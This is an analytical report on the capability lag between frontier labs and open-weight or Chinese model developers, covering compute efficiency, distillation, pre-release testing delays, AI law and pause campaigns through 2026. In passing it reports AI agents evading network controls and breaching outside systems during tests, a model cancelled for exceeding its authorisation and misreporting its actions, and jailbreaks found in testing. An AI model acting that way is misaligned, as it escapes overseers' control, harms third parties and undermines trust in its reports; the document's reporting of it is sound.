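| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and US models | Epoch Capabilities Index | From 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
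| Open-weight and closed models | Following furniture assembly from photos | 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |
| Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models | Cyber tasks only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the second figure covers only five months.

A Chinese model first scored higher than GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Open-weight models from any country took about as long to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took them more than a year, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do it. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, although it did not fully catch up.

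When Epoch AI compared Chinese and US models, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, is within a point of o3 in Epoch's May 2026 table, close enough to have counted as level in the earlier comparison. That makes the lag seven and a half months, close to the average.

AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. A harder test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders at hacking when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on this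 test was longer than the headline range. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. In 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

### What makes the lag look shorter

How far followers appear to lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, and developers know which benchmarks people will look at. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones.

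*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot had no reason to publish benchmarks on which its model did badly, so the list was likely to flatter it. AISI and its US counterpart then tested how well Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It was the best open-weight model so far, but The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

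The leaders' unreleased models also make the lag look shorter than it is. Analysts can date a capability level only from models they have scores for, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. If a leader reached a level in March and released the model in July, a follower that matched it in October would appear to be three months behind instead of seven.

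These effects all make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. A smaller effect makes them look further behind, because AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models by not adjusting its set-up to get their best performance.

### The prediction for 3 December 2026

In mid-2026, a chart circulated on social media showing the lag on the Artificial Analysis index shrinking steadily from summer 2024. Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the line in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and found that it reached zero on that date.

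He did not take the date very seriously himself. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was just under five months and had barely changed over time. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind on coding to one or two months behind, but on most other tests the lag had grown moderately.

The prediction looked most likely to come true in July, when Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader. By mid-November, about two weeks before the predicted date, it looked very unlikely. The leader scored 65 on the new version of the index, and the best open-weight model had scored 46 in late October. An open-weight model would have had to gain about 19 points to match the leader, more than the leaders gained on Epoch's index in the whole previous year, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

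Part of the reversal came from the change of version, but the extrapolation was weak anyway, and the 18-benchmark average was a better guide. A straight line that reaches zero in December 2026 is negative in 2027, which would put open-weight models ahead of all others, and the data gave no reason to expect that.

### How much less compute a follower needs

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, because their methods and training data improve. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and took about 3.3e25 FLOP to train. Three months later, DeepSeek released an update of R1 that scores 142.2 and took 4.0e24 FLOP to train, about an eighth as much.

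Researchers call the fall in compute needed for a fixed performance algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates its speed at 3x to 60x a year. The low end comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, including a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

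The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the paper identifies the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. Across the scores, it fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x a year.

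The two studies measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. MIRI's study also covers the later stages, where developers have recently made some of their biggest gains, and it measures how cheaply followers can repeat something that already exists. Followers may do this partly by copying the leader, an option the leader doesn't have.

There is also too little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and got estimates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, but calls the method quite unreliable. It warns that if two models were released a month apart and the second used a fifth of the compute, a careless analysis could produce a yearly rate of 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million.

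The estimate also depends on the starting model. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months later, with about 1/86 of the compute, which implies an efficiency gain of more than 3,000x a year. But xAI got unusually little out of its compute, so much of that gain reflects the difference between the two companies. Statistical models that treat all developers as equally efficient can be wrong for the same reason. Epoch AI acknowledges in its newsletter that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of its estimates. Its best guess, covering all stages of training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

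The rate at which the compute requirement falls makes a large difference to a follower with a fixed budget. If the leader used G times as much compute as the follower can use, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the follower can match the leader's present model after ln G ÷ ln r years.

| Fall in required compute per year | Wait if the leader used 10 times as much | Wait if the leader used 50 times as much |
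|---|---|---|
| 3x | 25 months | 43 months |
| 10x | 12 months | 20 months |
| 60x | 7 months | 11 months |

DeepSeek made up a factor of eight in three months, faster than even the highest rate implies. It may have started out more efficient than Anthropic, or learned from other companies' models. The compute figure for R1 does not include any compute those companies used.

### Why small developers may gain less

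Some improvements work better with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two of them. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3e16.

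If that pattern holds, the leaders gain the most from a published method, and a follower can't get the full gain until it trains at a similar scale. The evidence is thin, though, because the largest experiments used 1e18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from them to 1e23, a factor of 100,000.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute matters most at the frontier. Over the period it studied, the compute behind the leading models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Below the frontier, however, the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Some developers also needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. That variation helps an efficient newcomer, but the paper still argues that nobody is likely to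 stay in the lead without rapidly growing compute.

### Copying from the leaders

Followers learn less from the leaders' publications than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. They think new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. A developer can also fine-tune someone else's open-weight model, although the result does not count as a new frontier model under some tests.

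Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, not its parameters or any publications. It can save a large amount of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on access from certain regions.

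Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate technique that leading developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the accusation as part of a long debate over what separates fraud from normal industry practice. Anthropic also competes with the three companies, and its count of exchanges does not show how much their models improved as a result.

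The numbers are compatible with a large effect on a narrow range of skills. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million would total 32 billion tokens, about a tenth of the text used for GPT-3. That is far too little to replace ordinary pretraining, but it could be a lot for the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a model to write code or use tools.

However much distillation helps a follower, it can't begin until the follower has access to the leader's model, so the follower's timing still depends on the leader's.

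### Why a short lag is not parity

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that better chips and methods have two effects. The access effect is that costs fall, so more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer can build a better model for the same money. In their model, the price of chips determines how much compute a developer's money buys, and the quality of its methods determines how much performance it gets from that compute. When chips or methods improve, a small developer reaches the leader's old level, while the leader reaches a higher one because it has the same chips and methods and more money.

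Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets the improvements at once. Both assumptions favor followers. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, so Pilz and colleagues expect the gap to widen.

Even so, the lag can be short. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth in spending, the improvement in chips and the improvement in methods to get a single growth rate for "effective compute", which it conservatively puts at about 10x a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would trail by a year. If effective compute grew 50x a year for both, the lag would shrink to seven months, even though the follower would still have only a tenth of the leader's compute.

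A follower that stays a steady distance behind the leader can meet some definitions of a frontier model but not others. Suppose the best follower is always four months behind. It will reach any fixed level, such as GPT-4's capability or a certain score on an unchanging benchmark, four months after the leader does, but it will never take first place.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that on 17 June 2026, GLM-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, 51, as a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had 60.

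A place in the top five falls between these cases. A follower four months behind can reach it if the leaders have released fewer than five better models in that time, and Kimi K3 ranked third in July 2026. By November the leaders were releasing models so often that a developer four months behind would have had little chance.

Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up wherever the leaders' performance reaches a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer brings a noticeable advantage on that task. A benchmark can also suggest a ceiling that doesn't exist, because a leader that scores 98% can gain at most two more points on that test, even if it is still improving at everything else.

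## How long pre-release testing delays a model

A follower's lag includes any time its finished model spends in pre-release testing, when staff and outside experts look for dangerous capabilities and faults. Testing has delayed releases by a few days to a few months. In the best-documented case, GPT-4, testing probably explains only part of the seven months between the end of training and release.

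### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, between 6.4 and 7.4 months later depending on the day in August. The launch announcement, *GPT-4*, says OpenAI spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, and *Our approach to AI safety* says it spent more than six months making the model safer and more aligned. Elsewhere OpenAI reported eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. That is longer than the whole interval, so it presumably counted both August and March as full months.

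According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022. More than 50 eventually took part, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. They tried to provoke harmful behaviour from early versions, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model and add safeguards, and kept testing it as it did so. The non-profit Alignment Research Center checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it probably could not. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

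The testing did not take much labour. According to the Financial Times (2023), each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on it over several months. For 50 experts, that is 500 to 2,000 hours, which five people working full-time could do in two and a half to ten weeks. The testing probably took longer than that because it was repeated, and a new round is only useful once there is a new version to test.

The main objection to calling this a seven-month testing delay is that much of the same work made the model useful. "Finished training" most likely means that GPT-4 had finished learning to predict text. At that stage, it was so awkward to use that even the expert testers struggled with it. OpenAI then fine-tuned it on people's ratings of its answers, which made it safer, more helpful and easier to control. The launch announcement lists better factual accuracy alongside more reliable refusals. On OpenAI's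 internal tests, the launch version did 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding one kind of false statement and 29 points better at avoiding another. Even a company with no interest in safety would have wanted most of these improvements before selling the model.

On the other hand, OpenAI had a usable version well before March. The early model it gave the experts could already follow instructions but had minimal safeguards. OpenAI said one reason it took eight months was that it worried about setting off a race between developers. It recruited forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk. OpenAI released the model anyway, but part of the eight months was a deliberate delay.

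Testing and safety work delay a release only by the months that don't overlap with the work of making the model useful. For GPT-4, the two together took about seven months, so if making the model useful took four, testing added three. OpenAI's documents don't give the split. Testing alone seems most likely to have added a few months, and at most seven.

### Testing in days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the claim to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says some testers had less than a week, which one of them called reckless. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson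 referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, the rules OpenAI uses to decide which safeguards a model needs.

City AM exaggerates the change by comparing these few days with six months for GPT-4. The six months cover nearly everything OpenAI did to the model after its initial training, while the few days cover only the time testers had to evaluate a model. Testing time still fell, because GPT-4's outside testers had several months. By 2025 OpenAI was also releasing models more often, and a small update to a model it had already tested may need less testing than an entirely new one.

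Short tests can still find serious faults. When AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its public release in 2026, it found universal jailbreaks within hours. These are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on a range of forbidden requests. OpenAI says it fixed these jailbreaks before the release. But a tester with less than a week could easily miss a dangerous capability that appears only after days of work on a hard task.

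### Delays, restricted access and cancellations in 2026

Delays grew longer again in 2026, mainly because models had become much better at hacking. They also took different forms. A developer can postpone a release, limit it at first to a few approved users, or cancel it.

| Date | Model | What happened | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-4 | Delay, partly for testing | At most 7.4 months, and probably a few months for testing alone |
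| Reported in April 2025 | Several OpenAI models | Shorter tests | Days, sometimes less than a week |
| June to July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Restricted access, then a public release | About two weeks |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Delay to some parts, and restricted access to the strongest hacking features | Several weeks |
| By September 2026 | A Muse model from Meta | Delay over safety and security | Length unclear |
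| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancellation | Successor released on 17 November |
| November 2026 | New Anthropic models | Delay to general release | No fixed end |

GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of restricted access. In late June, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the model's release over security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI released the model to the public about two weeks later, on 9 July (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which Anthropic later released again.

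According to Rediff, OpenAI said it had held back parts of the GPT-6 Astra release for several weeks to build and test stronger protections. At first, only vetted users could use the most advanced hacking features. Most customers waited weeks, but those who didn't pass the vetting had no set date for getting the full model.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) gives October as the expected release date. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model had not quite met the standard for "staying within scope and authorisation" or for telling users accurately what it had done.

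OpenAI released GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to paying ChatGPT users and developers on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, users waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. The cancellation therefore had about the same effect on timing as a delay. OpenAI could recover quickly because it had another version on the way. A start-up with only one large model would have to retrain it, and might have to raise more money first.

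### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic, which press reports partly confused. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to the model's public release. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, applies the six weeks to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) distinguishes the release delay from the pretraining delay.

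There were in fact four measures:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks harmful requests. It gave no end date.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.
- It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and may extend this if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.
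- It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models.

Only the first two are delays for testing and safeguards on an existing model. Anthropic is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computers that better protect its models from theft. Unlike a delay after training, a delay before training holds up the model itself as well as its release. OpenAI similarly paused training of its most capable systems briefly and resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

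WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because US developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

Delays are also expensive. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors match it. If that period lasts four months, a six-week delay uses up about a third of it. A start-up whose first model isn't the best available has no lead to lose, but it may have investors waiting for a product, and its model's rank can fall during the delay.

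### What the law requires before release

None of the main US and European laws on frontier models sets a waiting period before release. They mostly require developers to assess risks and publish information.

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, which Grok-2 and several Chinese models had passed by the end of 2024. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any serious risks they find. This takes time, but the Act doesn't set a duration, and developers can do much of the work while still fine-tuning the model.

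**California's SB 53** requires developers of models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP to publish a transparency report by the day they release a new model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, including publishing their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up like SSI, which has no revenue, could therefore train one of the largest models in the world and be subject only to the lighter rules.

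The California law hasn't held up releases. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without a transparency report, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this may have broken the law. Even if the law required a report, writing one would have taken little work compared with training the model.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also focuses on large developers' published safety plans and incident reports. **Illinois' SB 315** goes further by requiring annual audits by independent third parties from 2028. According to the Center for AI Safety, it is the first state law to do so. These audits examine the developer once a year, so a new model probably wouldn't have to wait for one.

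The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic and several other leading companies signed it and promised to police themselves, but a newcomer that hasn't signed it has made no such promise. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with nearly the same access as employees.

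A start-up close to the frontier would exceed both compute thresholds, because the leaders' runs are already several times larger than 1e26 FLOP. It would then have to do the European risk assessment and publish the Californian report. Together these might take a company weeks the first time, or less if it starts during training.

So far, the US government has caused longer delays through informal requests than through any of these laws. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the administration asked it to. By then, an executive order had called on certain developers to submit their models for review, but submission was voluntary. Such requests are harder to forecast than laws because the government can make or drop one within days. They are also more likely to affect companies whose models already worry officials, mostly the leading developers.

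Amodei wants Congress to go further by requiring testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and by banning the training or release of models above certain levels of capability until their safeguards improve. These rules would delay releases. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 10% chance that the US government would have a formal veto over frontier model releases before 2028.

### Forecasts of a release without outside testing

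*Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), a Metaculus question from January 2025, bears directly on whether a newcomer could skip outside tests. The forecast was 60% in October 2025, from 49 forecasters, and had risen to 75% by June 2026, from 63 forecasters. Some of that rise may come from the 14 additional forecasters rather than from people changing their minds.

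Over the same months, the forecast that the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 also rose, from 25% to 34%. The two trends are compatible because one untested model anywhere in the world is enough for a "yes" on the first question. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028 is 15 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If there are also 15 in 2029, and each has an independent 6% chance of being released without an outside evaluation, the chance that at least one is released that way is 1 − 0.94^15, or about 60%. A 9% chance for each gives about 76%, so a forecast of 75% is consistent with outside testing of more than nine models in ten.

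Outside testing is voluntary and can stop. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports in September 2026 that AISI would not get to test new models from either developer, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. The models may still have had other outside tests, and Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to its employees', according to Johnson. But if the best-known developers can choose their testers, a newcomer can probably choose to have none, and outside testing would then not delay its release.

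### How much a delay moves the forecasts

A delay of a few months makes little difference to a central estimate of 2030. In the earlier example of a forecaster whose median is the end of 2030, adding three months of testing to every possible release date lowers the chance of a release by then from 50% to about 48%, and adding six months lowers it to about 47%. The median date moves by exactly the length of the delay, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the forecast. FutureSearch's 80% range for SSI, for example, covers almost 12 years.

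An early estimate is more sensitive to delays, because even a short one can push a release past the end of the year. If a model is equally likely to be ready on any day of the year, a delay of D months has a D ÷ 12 chance of pushing its release into the next year, for delays of up to 12 months. That chance is about 4% for GPT-5.6's two weeks, 12% for six weeks, 25% for three months, and nearly 60% for GPT-4's full seven months.

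A seven-month delay would have moved xAI's Grok-3 from February to September 2025, still in time for the early estimate. Grok 4, which ranked first in July 2025, would have slipped to February 2026, when it would probably no longer have led. The delay couldn't have changed the result under the compute tests, which don't depend on a release.

The effect on a follower's lag depends on who has to wait. Take a newcomer that would normally match the leader's models after six months, and a testing delay of three months:

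| Who waits three months | The newcomer's release | Lag behind the leader's public models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | On time | 6 months |
| Only the newcomer | 3 months late | 9 months |
| Only the leaders | On time | 3 months |
| Everyone | 3 months late | 6 months |

When only the newcomer waits, it also falls in rank. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, so a three-month delay puts a model about 3.5 points further behind the leaders. A responsible start-up could easily face such a delay. Anthropic paused its releases because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and a company releasing its first model would have to build such classifiers from scratch.

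The opposite case, in which only the leaders wait, looks closer to what happened in 2026. The US government's requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which also had the longest voluntary delays. Neither the requests nor the delays applied to Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 a week after GPT-5.6 became public. But delaying the leaders' releases helps such a follower less than the table suggests, because the leaders can keep using an unreleased model for their own research, and a follower that relies on distillation has to wait for access to it. If the leaders hold back every model for three months, the lag also shrinks only once, by three months, and then stays there.

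A pause in training has a larger effect, because the leaders' next models also arrive later. The newcomer described earlier, with a fiftieth of the leader's compute, reaches parity in 2.8 years if its compute grows 20x a year while the leader's grows 5x. If the leader's growth stops for six weeks, its compute ends up lower than it would have been by a factor of about 1.2, and the newcomer catches up about seven weeks sooner. A newcomer growing only 10x a year would need 5.6 years without the pause and about 14 weeks less with it. For the newcomer to reach parity a year sooner, the leader would have to pause for about ten months in the first case and five in the second, while the newcomer continued at full speed.

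## Whether public campaigning delays a model

No public campaign has been shown to delay the release of a frontier model, whether from an established developer or a new one. Developers paused training and releases in 2026, but mostly after security incidents involving their own models. Local opposition has delayed data centres, which could affect models trained a few years from now.

A campaign could delay a new developer in four ways:

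| Route | What would have to happen | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators ban or license training or release above some level | None of the main US or EU laws does this |
| Voluntary pause | The newcomer agrees to stop | Some leaders have paused, each on its own terms |
| Investors and staff | Investors hold back money, or key researchers leave | No clear case at a research start-up |
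| Local opposition | Officials block a site that the newcomer can't replace | Many sites blocked or delayed, with no known effect on a model |

### Open letters from 2023 to 2025

The best-known campaign began in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

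No major developer announced a pause. By May, Google was training Gemini, whose largest version took more compute than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so the letter probably wasn't the reason.

Even full compliance would have done little to hold back newcomers, because a pause on training above a fixed level stops the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up. Inflection-2, which came out that November, used about half of GPT-4's compute, so Inflection could have trained it during the pause.

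PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, made a narrower complaint in 2025 about Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to assess the risks of its models before release and to explain any role that governments and other outsiders played in the assessments. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* reports that Google made the model available to everyone on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety report 22 days later. On 28 April, Google added a mention of external testers, without naming them.

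PauseAI's complaint came too late to affect Google's release. Google had already improved its report in April, after questions from journalists. PauseAI also wanted disclosure more than delay, and a company can disclose who tested its model without delaying the release.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. No major government has adopted such a ban, and even under one, a newcomer could release a model comparable to today's best. SSI is the main exception among the start-ups, because superintelligence is the only product it has promised.

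### Calls from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world lacks these tools.

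The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the open letter's signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* likewise interprets the letter as a request to prepare for later coordination. A start-up's whole staff could therefore sign it without delaying the release of a frontier model.

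The letter's supporters have reason to ask for so little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, although any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. A newcomer has even less reason to slow down voluntarily, since it gains ground by continuing while the leaders wait.

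Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a way around this. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They all resume once they have adequate precautions. In the weakest version, only public pressure enforces the pause, and in the strongest, the law does. The hardest part for a newcomer is pausing because of another developer's model. In 2026, developers seem to have paused mainly because of their own models.

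In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further than the letter. It proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match that commitment and that Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. An embedded evaluator might find a reason to delay a model, but neither Amodei nor Altman promised to delay any.

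Protesters have made stronger demands with much smaller numbers. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek version of an AFP report, reports that about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices on 14 November 2026 to call for the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Hundreds marched in London the same month for a pause, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations for a US walkout on 20 October. They include a nurses' union and several environmental groups, so the cause is attracting people from outside the AI world.

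### Forecasts of restraint and the pauses of 2026

In early November 2025, Metaculus users thought voluntary restraint by AI labs was very unlikely before 2026. They gave a 0.5% chance that three or more frontier labs would jointly commit to limit their models' capabilities, and a 0.1% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons.

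Those figures covered only the last two months of 2025. If the 0.1% risk had continued at the same rate, it would have added up to a little over half a per cent by late September 2026. By then, three pauses had taken place:

- OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
- Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.
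- In late September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

The last of these might have counted as a "yes" if the question had stayed open another year. Nothing in 2026 clearly matches the other question. The White House accord had enough signatories, but they agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, with no limit on what their models could do.

All three pauses followed security incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during internal testing and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. The September pause came after another OpenAI agent evaded its network controls.

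### Separating campaigns from incidents

The US government had already restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and slowed the release of GPT-5.6 before the letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, so the letter can't have caused those delays.

A developer's conditions for resuming training also help show why it paused. OpenAI restarted training after cutting off its models' internet access, which fixed the fault behind the incident. A company giving in to the Future of Life Institute would more likely have set a limit on capability or waited for a public decision.

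Comparing companies gives some further evidence. The July letter had signatories at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed serious incidents and paused training. Google released several new models that autumn. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security without a known incident of the same kind, and one exception matters a good deal in a comparison of only four companies.

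The earlier campaigns support the same conclusion, since no pause followed the letters of 2023 and 2025, when there had been no comparable incident. But there is no case of a serious incident occurring when nobody was campaigning. Years of warnings may have made executives and officials take the July incident more seriously.

Anthropic's delays of 30 November are the hardest to classify. They came 11 weeks after Amodei's essay, so the company was partly acting on its chief executive's argument. But the work it planned for the delays, on misuse classifiers and protection against theft, looks more like a response to security problems. Internal records of who proposed the delays, and why, would be better evidence than the dates.

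### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Historians have the same difficulty with older technologies. In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the site of a planned nuclear power station in Seabrook, New Hampshire. The owners finished the first reactor in 1986 but could not run it commercially until 1990.

A dispute over evacuation plans took up most of those four years. US regulators had tightened their requirements for such plans after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Part of the area around Seabrook was in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to submit plans, citing the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Protesters had made the plant unpopular, but the rules adopted after Three Mile Island allowed Dukakis to block it, and Chernobyl gave him a reason to do so.

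Opposition explains less about the US nuclear industry as a whole. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, and many did so because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive.

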